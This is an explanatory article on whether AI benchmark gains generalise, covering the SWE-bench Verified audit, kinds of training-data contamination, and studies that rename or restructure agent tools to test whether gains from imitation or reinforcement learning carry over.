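# New tools and post-cutoff tasks as checks on AI benchmark gains

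## What would it mean for a benchmark gain to generalise?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, publish benchmark scores with most releases, and readers take a rising score as a sign that the models are becoming more able. A benchmark gain is a rise in score on the same tasks, either from one model to the next or after some training. The newer model may be better at the kind of work the tasks represent, or its training data may have contained the tasks, their answers, or a lot of material in the same form. A gain generalises to the extent that it carries over to tasks that require the same ability but that the model did not see, in content or in form, during training.

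### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of programming ability that it had released in 2024. The benchmark has 500 tasks, each a real issue from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model is given a description of the issue and the code from before the fix, and must write a change to the code, called a patch. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, patches are graded automatically, and to pass, a patch must make one set of tests go from failing to passing while another set keeps passing. The model is not shown either set of tests.

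OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the decision. One is that many of the tests were bad. At least six software engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. They found that 59.4% of these tasks had material faults in the tests or the task description. For example, the tests for a task from the pylint project import a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so they reject any solution that lacks a function with that name.

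The 59.4% fault rate applies only to the 138 tasks (27.6% of the benchmark) on which a strong model struggled, where one would expect more broken tests. That is 82 faulty tasks, or about 16% of all 500 if the rest are sound, which is still well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of a 5–10% error rate. Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, now carries the label "Flawed".

The other reason is that models had seen some of the tasks in training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) about each task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach to draw out anything they had retained. All three reproduced specifics of some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, produced details of the task description and the exact fix, including line numbers.

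These two faults make each other worse. If a test requires a function name that the description doesn't mention, a model working from the description is very unlikely to pass, while one that has retained the original fix can pass easily. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One, from the web framework Django, requires an `edit_only` parameter that the description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the parameter and roughly which version of Django had introduced it.

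Thirty-one tasks are 6.2% of the benchmark, and the best published score had risen by 6 points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Near the top of the scale, then, remembering a few dozen fixes can add about as much to a score as half a year of apparent progress. This doesn't prove that exposure produced the rise, since earlier models may have solved many of the same 31 tasks, and a model can sometimes guess a conventional name.

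OpenAI goes further and concludes that gains on the benchmark no longer reflect meaningful improvement in real software development. The published evidence is weaker than this conclusion requires, because it gives striking examples but no count of how many tasks each model had seen and no estimate of how this affected any model's score.

In a more demanding sense, a gain generalises if it also carries over from passing a test to doing the job. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified whether they would accept patches that the automatic grader had passed. They would have rejected many of them. A gain could fail this standard without any contamination, because the tests require less than a maintainer does. Discussing the narrower question of whether a gain holds up on another test of the same kind requires some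 vocabulary.

### Agents, tools and harnesses

SWE-bench Verified tests agents. An agent is a model that repeatedly takes an action, receives the result, and uses it to choose the next action. It acts through tools, which are functions it can call to do something or fetch information, such as "cancel order" in an online shop's system. For SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI provides a tool that runs commands and others that view and edit files.

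The model only produces text, including tool calls. The software around it, called the harness, runs those calls, passes back the results and manages how much of the history stays in the model's input. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, points out that a test of "an agent" is always a test of the harness and the model together. A score can therefore rise without any change to the model. According to Epoch AI's records, it upgraded the harness, the test environments and the limits on text length for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, then ran key models again, and their scores improved significantly.

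A model learns which tools it has from the tool schema, a declaration supplied by the harness. In the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, each tool definition contains a name, a description and a specification of the arguments. The schema also sets how actions are grouped into tools. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example from ALFWorld, a simulated household. The original schema has 13 tools with names such as Go, Take, Heat and Slice. The same operations can also be grouped into five broader tools, where the agent picks the operation through an argument.

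Regrouping the tools does not change the household. An agent that has to heat a potato must still find it, pick it up and carry it to the microwave, in that order. These steps and their dependencies are the task structure. In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) conclude more generally that a schema is only one representation of the actions available to an agent. A tool for modifying an order can take many equivalent forms, and benchmark designers usually pick one and keep it. If a model has practised with that form, its score reflects the practice as well as its ability.

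### How a model comes to meet a test in training

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection, much of it from the public web. Most of the model's general knowledge comes from this stage, and the collection can easily include a public benchmark. In post-training, developers then refine the model for particular kinds of work. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of that year's international scientific report on AI safety, improvements in capability increasingly come from post-training.

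Post-training can use demonstrations or rewards. For agents, training on demonstrations means trajectory fine-tuning, which is supervised training on recorded step-by-step solutions. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which a strong "teacher" model works through tasks in some environment and the developer trains a weaker model to imitate the recordings. In reinforcement learning, which uses rewards, the model attempts the tasks itself, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely.

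Either way, the model can become familiar with a test without seeing any of its tasks. Gu and colleagues stress that when the recordings come from the benchmark's own environment, the model has already been trained on the tool names, descriptions and call format, so only the tasks are new.

A model's training cutoff is the date after which its developer says no training data was collected. Outsiders mostly have to take this date on trust. A post-cutoff task is one whose content first appeared after the cutoff, so whether a task qualifies depends on the model. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) lists a cutoff of October 2023 for DeepSeek-R1 and July 2024 for its successor, R1-0528. A problem that first appeared in January 2024 is therefore post-cutoff for R1 but not for R1-0528.

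### Exposure is not score inflation

Contamination means that test tasks, their answers or close derivatives are present in the training data. Exposure is the fact that a model saw such material, whether or not it helped. Score inflation is the part of the score that the model owes to exposure:

score inflation = score with exposure − score of the same model without exposure

Measuring how much leaked material inflated a commercial model's score requires comparing that score with the score of an otherwise identical model trained without the material. Nobody has trained such a model. Proof that a model can recite a task doesn't show how much the leak inflated its score, because the model might have solved the task anyway.

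*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) avoids this problem by constructing both terms. Singh wrote 2,048 new tasks in SQL (a database language) and Python, each with four possible values to insert into a piece of code. Exactly one value passes all the hidden tests, and nothing in the task reveals which, so a model that hasn't been given the answer can only guess. For each model and language, Singh then trained two adapters (small sets of extra weights), giving each the answers to a different half of the tasks. Every task therefore has an exposed score and an unexposed score from the same underlying model.

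Without exposure, accuracy was about 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four options. With exposure, it ranged from 28.05% to 35.67%, a gain of 3.22 to 10.66 percentage points depending on the model and the language. The gain is clear but small, given that each answer appeared 64 times in training (32 times in each of two formats) and that even the best result left nearly two thirds of the tasks wrong. The exact figures depend on Singh's settings, including how strongly he applied the adapters, so they are not estimates for any commercial model. They do show that a model can get most answers wrong even when it is known to have seen them repeatedly in training.

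Scores on ordinary benchmarks are harder to interpret, because a model can solve some of the tasks by ability. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, that were trained on different data. One copy trained on 15,000 clean examples and averaged 42.47% across six benchmarks. Another trained on 10,000 clean examples plus three repetitions of all six benchmarks in full, and averaged 53.27%. The two copies still tied at 77.5% on one of the six, the mathematics competition AMC23, so training on the entire test produced no visible inflation there. A third copy saw no benchmark tasks but trained on 1.2 million clean examples, and it averaged 61.18%. Someone who saw only the three averages could not tell which rise came from the leak.

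Inflated scores can still rank models correctly. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) explains that if all models have memorised a benchmark to a similar degree, their scores rise together and the order stays the same. This gives some reassurance to a buyer choosing between models released in the same month, but not to anyone using the scores to judge how fast AI is improving.

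### Four routes through training

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) argues that keeping a test secret blocks only one of several routes to contamination. It sorts contamination by what the information in the training data is about, and defines it broadly enough to include familiarity with a type of task.

Direct contamination, the familiar case, happens when a developer collects training data from a public website that includes the benchmark's tasks. Training on translated or reworded versions of the tasks counts too. A secret test set prevents this as long as it stays secret.

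Derivative contamination occurs when a benchmark's tasks never leak but the material they were made from gets into a model's training data. Angulo and colleagues imagine a private benchmark in clinical genetics with questions written from published case reports. The reports are on the web, so the model may have learned the answers from them. SWE-bench Verified has the same weakness, because the fixes were public in the projects' own repositories before the benchmark existed and would have stayed public even if the list of tasks had been hidden.

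Temporal contamination concerns tasks that ask for a prediction. Suppose a test gives the evidence available some years ago and asks which gene causes a disease. If researchers have since identified the gene, and the model's training data runs past the discovery, the model can recall what it was supposed to infer. This can happen even if the question itself is new and private.

The distributional kind is the hardest to define. The task is new, but its pattern is so common in training that the model can solve it without the intended reasoning. Angulo and colleagues give the example of school word problems, where models that do well on newly written ones often fail when someone changes the names and numbers or adds an irrelevant clause. They argue that this kind changes what the score measures, whereas the other kinds inflate the score. The boundary is debatable, because familiarity with a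 common pattern is also a large part of what people mean by skill. Whether it counts against a model depends on what the benchmark is meant to test.

Their taxonomy has a fifth type, "acquired" contamination, which happens during the test, so changing the training data would not prevent it. An agent might find the fix in the later version history of the project it is repairing. Epoch AI deletes that history and blocks network access to prevent this.

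### The logic of the two checks

Commercial models have no otherwise identical version that was never exposed to the test, so researchers change the test instead. If a gain depends on some feature of the old test, it should shrink when that feature is removed and everything else stays the same. In an invented example, an earlier model scores 40% on the original test and 38% on the altered one, while a later model scores 60% and 45%. The gain falls from 20 points to 7, so 13 points seem to have depended on the removed feature.

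Comparing the two gains is safer than looking only at the later model's fall from 60% to 45%, since part of that fall may be due to the altered test being harder. The earlier model's change in score gives an estimate of the extra difficulty, but only a rough one, because an alteration can lower one model's score more than another's for reasons unrelated to training data. A gain that does not shrink did not depend on the feature that was removed, but it may depend on another that remained.

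One check changes the tools but keeps the task structure, for instance by renaming the actions. Gu and colleagues reason that a model that has learned what the tools do should still perform well, while one that has memorised particular calls should perform worse.

The other check uses post-cutoff tasks, which were created after the model's training cutoff and so cannot have been in its training data if the stated cutoff is right. Models sometimes score lower on these than on comparable older tasks. This is called post-cutoff decay, and it is a common reason to suspect that the older tasks leaked into the training data.

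## How can the tools change while the task stays the same?

To find out whether a benchmark gain depends on familiar tools, a researcher has to change the tools while keeping the task the same. Early tests of unfamiliar tools did not separate the effects of new tools from those of new tasks. They used held-out splits, in which the test data contains tools or websites missing from the training data. *ToolLLM* (Qin, Liang and colleagues, 2023) collected 16,464 APIs (functions that one program offers to others over the internet) in 49 categories, such as weather and e-commerce. It tested models on new requests for tools seen in training, on new tools from a familiar category, and on tools from a category absent from training. *Mind2Web* (2023), a dataset of tasks on real websites, has a similar progression. Its test tasks include 252 on websites seen in training, 177 on new websites in familiar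 subject areas, and 912 in two subject areas absent from training, Information and Service.

These splits are now outdated as a check for contamination, although *ToolOmni* (2026) still uses the ToolLLM data and *Learning to Learn from Multimodal Experience* (2026) still uses the Mind2Web settings. A split only holds out tools from a model trained on the matching training set, and a developer who later gathers text from the public web may collect both parts. The two parts can also overlap from the start. *AdaptAgent* (2024) compared the wording of tasks in Mind2Web and found highly similar pairs between the training set and the test set for familiar websites. The bigger problem is that new tools and websites bring new tasks, so a lower score may only mean that the new tasks are harder.

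*GenTool* (He, Neville and colleagues, 2025) came closer by crossing seen and unseen requests with seen and unseen tools. In one of the four combinations, the model gets a request it saw in training, but the right tool for it is new. The new tool may also do more than the old one, for instance by returning restaurants with their cuisines where the old tool returned only the restaurants. The model then has to make a different choice as well as a different call. To isolate the effect of the interface, a test has to keep the underlying functions the same and change only how the model calls them.

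### From a new name to a new domain

Take an invented online shop. A customer has ordered a jacket in the wrong size and wants a medium. The agent has three tools:

- `search_items` takes a product and a size, and returns the numbers of matching items.
- `select_item` takes the order number and an item number, prepares the exchange and returns an exchange number.
- `confirm_change` takes the exchange number and updates the order.

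The agent has to search, select and confirm in that order, because each later step needs a number returned by the one before it. The table shows the search step under different changes, ordered from the smallest, which affects a single name, to the largest, which affects the whole subject matter.

| Change to the tools | How the agent performs the search |
|---|---|
| None | `search_items(product="jacket", size="M")` |
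| Synonyms for names | `find_articles(product="jacket", size="M")` |
| Meaningless names | `tool_c3(product="jacket", size="M")` |
| Reworded descriptions | the call stays as it was |
| Nested arguments | `search_items(query={product: "jacket", size: "M"})` |
| Merged tools | `shop(operation="search_items", product="jacket", size="M")` |
| Split tools | `search_items_size_m(product="jacket")` |
| Several dependent calls | `open_search()`, `set_product(id, "jacket")`, `set_size(id, "M")`, `run_search(id)` |
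| New domain | `search_slots(specialty="dermatology", day="Tuesday")` |

Suppose a model has memorised recorded solutions from this shop, including the exact text of each call, without learning what the tools do. How much of what it memorised is still useful?

When a tool's name is replaced with a synonym, the arguments, values and order of steps that worked before are still right. The model only has to swap one name for a similar one, which it can do without reading the descriptions, but some models still fail. In one example, Gu and colleagues renamed the action `click` to `press` in WebShop, a simulated online shop. An agent trained on recordings from the original shop called `click`, received an error message with the instruction to use `press`, and called `click` again.

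Meaningless names are a stricter test, because similarity between words no longer helps. Liu and colleagues rename a tool called `set_thermostat` to `fn_1748c5` but keep its description, so the agent has to work out from the description which tool it needs. The agent can still recognise some tools from their arguments alone, such as a search tool that takes a product and a size. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* makes this harder by renaming the arguments too, though to meaningful synonyms, so that `Go(receptacle="drawer 1")` becomes `NavigateTo(destination="drawer 1")`.

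Rewording the tool descriptions leaves every memorised call valid, so on its own it can't catch a model that copies calls and ignores the descriptions. It becomes useful when the tools also have meaningless names, because the description is then the main evidence of what a tool does. Liu and colleagues also have a variant that deletes the descriptions and keeps the names.

Nesting puts a tool's arguments inside another object. A memorised call then has the wrong structure, but its tool name, argument names and values are still correct.

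Merging and splitting move information between a tool's name and its arguments. In Liu and colleagues' thermostat domain, full merging turns 13 tools into one called `execute`, and the old tool names become the permitted values of an argument called `operation`. A model that has memorized `set_thermostat` will still find that name in the schema and can use it as an argument value. Splitting moves the heating mode out of the arguments and into the name, giving `set_thermostat_mode_heat`. A tool can also be split by number, with one version for temperatures below 20 and another for 20 and above, so the agent must compare the requested temperature with the cut-off before picking a tool.

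Combining changes removes more of these cues. For example, the household schema with five tools combines merging with renaming. The call for moving to the drawer becomes `ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="drawer 1")`. The original tool name, `Go`, no longer appears, and the original argument name, `receptacle`, remains only in the new tool's name.

When the tools are changed so that one action takes several dependent calls, the agent can still follow the same plan of searching, selecting and confirming, but it can't complete the search step just by reproducing memorised text. The agent has to open a search, keep the identifier it gets back, and include it in each later call. It can't have memorised this identifier, because the environment creates it during the test.

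The last row of the table replaces the shop with a clinic, where a patient wants a dermatology appointment on Tuesday. The agent searches for free slots, passes one slot number to `select_slot`, receives a provisional booking number, and passes that to `confirm_booking`. Memorising the shop's tool names, argument names or values no longer helps, but the memorised plan still works, because the agent still has to search, pick one of the results, confirm it, and carry a number from each step to the next. Every change in the table preserves this plan by design, so none of them can expose a model that has memorised it.

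### Checking that the task really is the same

Liu and colleagues turn most of this list into a formal system. They start from the benchmark's original, or native, schema, S₀, and produce each variant as

S_i = O(m, S₀)

where O is an operator, meaning a general way of rewriting a schema, and m is the method, meaning the particular choices made in applying it. For merging, m specifies which functions go together and how the merged tool takes its arguments. There are nine operators in three families:

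- Tool-set partitioning changes the boundaries between tools. Its operators are merge and split.
- Per-tool representation changes how a single tool looks. Its operators are nest arguments, rename, strip descriptions and reorder arguments.
- Cross-call dependency spreads an action over several calls. Its operators are transaction, reference resolution and schema discovery.

The four-call search in the shop is a transaction. Setting the thermostat this way takes five calls: one to open the transaction, one each to set the zone, mode and temperature, and one to commit the changes. The thermostat doesn't change until the last call. Under reference resolution, the agent exchanges a value such as "upstairs" for a handle, then passes the handle instead of the value. Under schema discovery, the agent starts without the tools' argument lists and has to request them before it can use the tools.

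Whatever the schema, the environment only ever executes native actions, which are records of an operation and its arguments. A decoder translates what the agent did into these:

D_i : T_i → Ω*

Here T_i is the set of completed sequences of calls under schema S_i, and Ω* is the set of sequences of native actions. In the shop, the decoder would map the four calls in the table to the single native action `search_items(product="jacket", size="M")`. It would produce the same result if the agent set the size before the product or recovered from a rejected call. In Liu and colleagues' main experiments, an attempt succeeds only if the decoded actions match the reference actions exactly, so one scoring rule works for every schema.

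The remaining component is a validator. Each task comes with a correct sequence of native actions. The operator translates this sequence into calls under the new schema, the system runs those calls, and the decoder recovers the native actions from them. The variant passes only if the recovered actions match the originals and the environment reaches the same state.

Without such a check, a drop in score could come from a programming error. If whoever split the shop's search tool had accidentally connected `search_items_size_m` to size S, every agent that called the right tool would get the wrong jackets. Scores would fall, and the models would appear to have depended on the old tool names. In roughly 50,000 checks, Liu and colleagues did find three errors in their own transformations before they tested any models, and none afterwards.

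The validator replays a known solution, which proves that a solution exists under the new schema but not that an agent could find one. A schema with meaningless tool names and no descriptions would pass, because the replayed solution already contains the right calls, but an agent would have to guess from the argument names what each tool does.

The validator also doesn't show that two schemas are equally hard to read. Across Liu and colleagues' 12 domains, a fully merged schema averages about 830 tokens (pieces of words) if all operations share one object for their arguments, about 1,300 if every argument of every operation has its own optional field, and 1,815 if each operation has a separate object. All three lead to the same native actions. A drop in performance under one of them could therefore come from a longer or more confusing schema rather than from what the model saw in training.

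Some variants also change two things at once. When Liu and colleagues add a prefix to each tool's name to show its class, they also show the agent all 168 tools, whereas a single domain has 13 to 18. They include another variant that shows all 168 tools under their original names, and comparing the two separates the effect of the prefix from that of the longer list.

Finally, the harness can cause a drop even when the schema is sound. For their tests on existing benchmarks, Liu and colleagues used a program to translate calls between the model and the benchmark. They found that the model's record of its earlier calls had to show them in the new form. If the record showed the translated native calls, the model copied the native names on its next turn, and the program discarded those calls as invalid. That setup also gives the model no error message and no chance to try again, while their main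 experiments allow both. An agent that uses an old name once and then corrects itself could pass in the main experiments and fail on the existing benchmarks.

### Shifts that change more than the interface

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) are concerned instead with what happens to an agent after deployment, when tools and requests no longer match those it was trained on. They call this setting OpenAgent. In an action-space shift, the tools available in the test differ from those in training (A_test ≠ A_train), and they distinguish three forms of it. Surface drift renames tools without changing their functions. Semantic conflict keeps a familiar name but changes the tool's documented function. Structural reconfiguration merges tools, splits them, or reverses the dependencies between them.

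Surface drift keeps the task the same and corresponds to the first rows of the table, but semantic conflict changes which call is correct. In one of Lv and colleagues' tests, `get_adult_cost_by_name` returned ticket prices during training, but its description now restricts it to service fees, and a tool with a new name returns the ticket price. An agent that follows its training makes the wrong call, which reveals reliance on the old name. But the test is harsher than renaming, because the old habit is now an error as well as a convention from another toolset.

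Reversed dependencies change the structure of the task. In Lv and colleagues' training environment, a model needs one call to get a place's coordinates from its name and another to get its telephone number from the coordinates. After the reversal, one tool returns the telephone number directly from the name. A lower score after this change could mean that the model memorised the order of steps, but it could also mean that the model has difficulty working out a new plan.

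The word "merge" covers two changes. In Liu and colleagues' framework, merged tools share a name, but the agent still performs each action separately. Lv and colleagues also test a composite tool that performs two consecutive steps. In the shop, this would be a tool that finds the medium jacket and prepares the exchange in one call. The order could end up in the same state, but the agent would have one fewer decision to make.

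The move from shop to clinic is an example of what Lv and colleagues call a compositional domain shift. The requests, the tools and the results that the tools return all change together, while a latent structure, G, which corresponds to the task structure, stays the same. One of their examples is a search-select-confirm chain. G would not be preserved if the clinic required a referral number before the agent could search for slots, because that would add a new first step and a new dependency.

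Liu and colleagues' validator compares native actions and final states within one environment, so it can't show that tasks about two different subjects are equivalent. A booked appointment and an amended order are different states under any schema. Showing equivalence here depends on matching the tools by hand. Lv and colleagues do this when they change the subject from address lookup to medical registration, pairing each of 12 tools with a counterpart that has the same kind of input and output. For example, `caller_id_lookup`, which finds the name of a place from its telephone number, becomes `lookup_facility_by_hotline`. The pairing preserves the logic, but a model may still have more knowledge of one subject than the other. In the address environment, Lv and colleagues limit this by replacing place names and telephone numbers with random strings, so that the agent has to look them up.

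Their new domain also gives a memorising model more clues than the invented clinic does. `reverse_geocoding` becomes `reverse_medical_geocoding`, and `get_adult_cost_by_name` becomes `get_checkup_cost_by_name`. A model trained on the old names could use the shared words to pick out many of the new tools without recognising that the two tasks have the same structure.

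## Do gains from training survive a change of tools?

Changing the tools is most informative when researchers also know what the training added. They can then test a model before and after training, with both old and new tools, and measure how much of the gain remains. Three studies from 2026 allow this comparison. In them, gains from imitating recorded solutions often shrank substantially, while gains from reinforcement learning mostly remained as long as the order of the steps stayed the same.

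### Renaming the actions in 16 environments

Gu and colleagues published their test, PIPE (Perturb Interface Protocol for Evaluation), in February 2026. They applied it to 16 environments from two public collections, six from AgentBench and ten from AgentGym. Both collections include a version of ALFWorld, which is set in a household, and WebShop, which is set in a shop. The other environments include a simulated science laboratory called SciWorld, a database, a maze and the word game Wordle.

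Every environment gets two new sets of action names. One set uses synonyms, so in AgentGym's ALFWorld `go to` becomes `navigate to` and `take` becomes `grab`. The other uses meaningless codes such as `z1` and `z2`. The descriptions of the actions stay in place. A software layer translates the new names back before they reach the environment and returns an error message for any old name.

Some of the changes don't involve tools. In AgentBench's ALFWorld, Gu and colleagues changed only the labels `THOUGHT` and `ACTION`, which the agent writes before its reasoning and its move. In Wordle, they changed `Action:` to `Guess:`. A drop in performance in these environments shows dependence on an output format, which is a narrower finding than dependence on tool names.

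If s₀ is the score with the original names, s₁ the score with synonyms and s₂ the score with codes, the gap is

Δ = (s₁ + s₂)/2 − s₀

so a negative Δ means that the agent did worse with the new names. This is the convention in the paper's tables; its method section subtracts the other way round.

The largest falls are on AgentBench's WebShop, where only two names change, `search` and `click`. The AgentLM models were made by training Meta's LLaMA 2 on recordings from AgentBench. AgentLM-14b scored 61.2 with the original names, 4.44 with synonyms and 3.08 with codes, a Δ of −57.4. The two other AgentLM models fell about as far. OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which had no such training as far as Gu and colleagues know, rose from 46 to 56.4 with synonyms and 50.5 with codes.

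The comparison can't show whether 57 of AgentLM-14b's 61 points came from memorised names, because the AgentBench results include no LLaMA 2 model without the training. We therefore can't tell how well an untrained copy would have handled the new names. GPT-5-mini, which Gu and colleagues count among the untrained agents, also fell from 36.2 to 1.25 when codes replaced the names, though its score held up with synonyms. In AgentGym's version of the same shop, models trained on recordings kept most of their scores.

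### The calculation for ALFWorld

The AgentGym results are more informative because Gu and colleagues did the training themselves. They trained four open models (Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, and Google's Gemma3-4B and Gemma3-12B) on AgentGym's recorded solutions and tested each one before and after. The untrained copy serves as a control model, which lacks the suspected exposure, so its score shows how hard the changed test is in itself.

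These are the results for Qwen3-8B in ALFWorld:

| | Original names | Synonyms | Codes | Average with new names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46 | 47 | 52 | 49.5 |
| After training | 51 | 36.5 | 37.5 | 37 |
| Gain | +5 | −10.5 | −14.5 | −12.5 |

Someone who saw only the first column would report a modest improvement. With new names, the same training made the model clearly worse. The difference in differences subtracts one gain from the other:

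(37 − 49.5) − (51 − 46) = −12.5 − 5 = −17.5 points

The subtraction corrects for any change in difficulty caused by the new names, which seem to have made the tasks slightly easier here. It also cancels out any improvement in the model's general ability to run a household, because that would have raised its score under both sets of names. If the new names would otherwise have affected both copies equally, the remaining difference is the part of the training's effect that depends on the original names.

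Only part of the −17.5 points can be score inflation. Training added just 5 points under the original names, so at most 5 points of the trained model's score can come from having seen these recordings. The other 12.5 points were lost because the model became worse at using names it had previously handled well.

ALFWorld has 200 test tasks here, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the gain of 5 points could easily be chance. The difference in differences has a standard error of roughly 6 points if the four results are treated as independent, which makes −17.5 hard to attribute to chance. The other three models show a difference in the same direction.

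### Where part of the gain carried over

The same calculation gives quite different results in other environments. Each cell below shows the gain from training with the original names, followed by the average gain with the new names.

| Model | ALFWorld | SciWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | +23.0 → +1.5 | +33.9 → +10.3 | +57.4 → +49.0 |
| Gemma3-12B | +23.5 → −3.8 | +46.0 → +21.1 | +70.5 → +64.2 |
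| Qwen3-8B | +5.0 → −12.5 | +26.1 → +10.3 | +75.7 → +68.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.5 → −7.0 | +26.6 → +9.2 | +79.3 → +73.3 |

Between 85% and 93% of the gain survived in WebShop, between about 30% and 46% in SciWorld, and almost none in ALFWorld. So the models did learn something about shopping and laboratory work that they could use when the tools had other names.

The control matters most for Gemma3-4B in WebShop, where the trained copy's fall alone would suggest heavy dependence on the original names. When the names changed, the trained copy fell by 23 points and the untrained copy by 14.5, so only about 8.5 points of the fall are specific to training.

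BabyAI, a grid world in which the agent follows instructions, has the opposite problem. The trained Qwen3-8B passes the test on its own scores, with 79.9 under the original names and 81.9 on average under the new ones. But the untrained copy rose from 46.8 to 64.6 when the names changed, so training added 33 points under the original names and only 17 under the new ones. Part of what training taught may have been how to cope with awkward original names like `toggle and go through`, so the smaller gain doesn't have to mean that the model memorised anything.

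In a few environments, training produced no gain to test. With the original names, it cut Qwen3-8B's score from 80 to 16 in the maze and from 88 to 20 in Wordle.

Gu and colleagues attribute the differences between environments to the number of actions a model must learn and the number of recordings it learns from. SciWorld has 26 actions and ALFWorld 13, and with so many, memorising strings may be easier than learning what each action does. WebShop has only two actions and the most recordings, 3,930 against 2,120 for SciWorld and 2,420 for ALFWorld. AgentLM's collapse in AgentBench's WebShop partly fits this explanation, because its training collection has only 351 recordings for that environment. The results in AgentBench's database environment fit less well. It also has two actions, with 538 recordings, but the 70-billion-parameter AgentLM's score fell there from 42 to 2 and 13.3, while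 the scores of the two smaller AgentLM models did not fall.

Longer training sometimes helps. Gu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B for eight passes over the AgentBench recordings and tested it after each pass. On the database, its score with the original names rose early in training while its scores with new names fell, but the scores with new names later recovered. In SciWorld, using AgentGym's recordings, the gap between scores with original and new names persisted through all eight passes. A developer who chooses a version of the model by its original score alone could therefore pick one that handles new names worse than other versions do.

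### Calls to names that no longer exist

A lower score doesn't show why an agent failed, so Gu and colleagues counted "legacy" calls, which use the old names after they have been changed. In SciWorld, the trained Gemma3-4B made 13.2 legacy calls per task when the new names were synonyms and 14.3 when they were codes, up from 0.15 and 0.01 before training. Qwen3-8B went from almost none to 3.7 and 6.7. The agents were given the new names and received an error message each time they called an old one.

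Legacy calls don't fully explain the ALFWorld result. The trained Qwen3-8B averaged only 0.83 legacy calls per task there with synonyms and 0.39 with codes. The agent may have repeated the same legacy call until it ran out of steps in a few tasks, which could still leave the average this low, or it may have lost points in some other way. Agents can fail in other ways. For example, when asked in a database task how many medals a country had won, an AgentBench agent replied with the column heading "Total", then invented further questions from the user and answered them.

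Synonyms were also a harder test than codes for one model. In WebShop, the trained Gemma3-4B scored 50.6 with synonyms and 75.0 with codes, and it made 4.02 legacy calls per task with synonyms against 0.09 with codes. This is surprising, because `press` means nearly the same as `click`, while a code like `z2` means nothing. Perhaps a name similar to the old one makes the model more likely to use the old one, while a code makes it rely on the tool's description.

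The pattern reversed in SQLGym, a set of database questions. With synonyms, the untrained Gemma3-4B made 6.91 legacy calls per task, and the trained copy made 0.41. The "old name" here is the marker `sql` that opens a block of database code, which will have appeared many times in a model's pretraining data. An "untrained" agent has not trained on the recordings, but it may still have learned an interface well elsewhere.

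### Interface Reliance

To measure the preference for old names more directly, Gu and colleagues built versions of the environments in which both names work. If an agent understands that `go to` and `navigate to` do the same thing, it has no particular reason to favour the one from its training. For each task k, they count the calls to the old name and to its synonym, and combine the counts into a score called Interface Reliance:

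IR = exp[ (1/K) · Σₖ log( (old callsₖ + α) / (synonym callsₖ + α) ) ]

K is the number of tasks, and α is a small constant, normally 1, that prevents division by zero. An IR of 1 means no preference on average, and a higher value means a preference for the old names. Gu and colleagues run everything twice, with the order of the names swapped, because models may favour whichever name comes first in the instructions.

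The logarithm makes this a geometric mean, which keeps a few long tasks from dominating. In BabyAI, for example, GPT-3.5 made no old calls and one synonym call on some tasks, and 20 old calls and no synonym calls on others. With α = 1, the ratios are 0.5 and 21. Their ordinary average is 10.75, nearly all of it from the second ratio, while their geometric mean is about 3.2.

Training raised IR sharply in SciWorld, from 0.88 to 7.69 for Gemma3-4B and from 0.53 to 2.65 for Qwen3-8B. In ALFWorld, Qwen3-8B's IR rose only from 1.00 to 1.42, even though this is the case with the −17.5-point change. IR measures which name an agent picks when both are available, and an agent with a mild preference for the old name can still do badly once that name stops working.

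Scores and IR can even contradict each other. In AgentBench's WebShop, where AgentLM's scores collapsed, its IR is 1.00 for the middle-sized model and 0.93 for the largest. One possible explanation is that when an agent makes no recognised calls in a task, the ratio is α/α, which is exactly 1, so an agent that fails completely looks the same as one with no preference. We can't tell whether that happened here without the underlying counts.

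The size of a high IR also depends heavily on α. The highest value in the study, 15.5 for the middle-sized AgentLM in AgentBench's ALFWorld, becomes 29.8 with α = 0.5 and 8.3 with α = 2. IR is therefore better evidence that training created a preference than of how strong the preference is. The 15.5 also concerns the labels `THOUGHT` and `ACTION`, not tools.

### Imitation against reinforcement learning

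All the trained agents in PIPE learned from demonstrations. Lv and colleagues trained the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in both ways, which shows whether the problem lies in training itself. They used 6,050 training samples and 880 test samples, drawn from separate sets of places in Beijing. The tasks involve finding facts about these places, such as the telephone number for a set of coordinates or the distance between two addresses, and take one to six steps with 12 tools available.

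One copy of the model was trained on recorded solutions for 800 supervised steps. Another was trained with reinforcement learning for 280 steps, with 80% of the reward for a correct answer and 20% for the right format. For each changed test, Lv and colleagues report the accuracy and its ratio to the accuracy on the unchanged test. The first row of this table is calculated from those ratios.

| Test | Untrained (%) | Supervised (%) | Reinforcement learning (%) |
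|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged tools | 29.3 | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| Erased names | 22.4 | 65.2 | 86.0 |
| Reversed dependencies | 20.2 | 39.7 | 43.6 |
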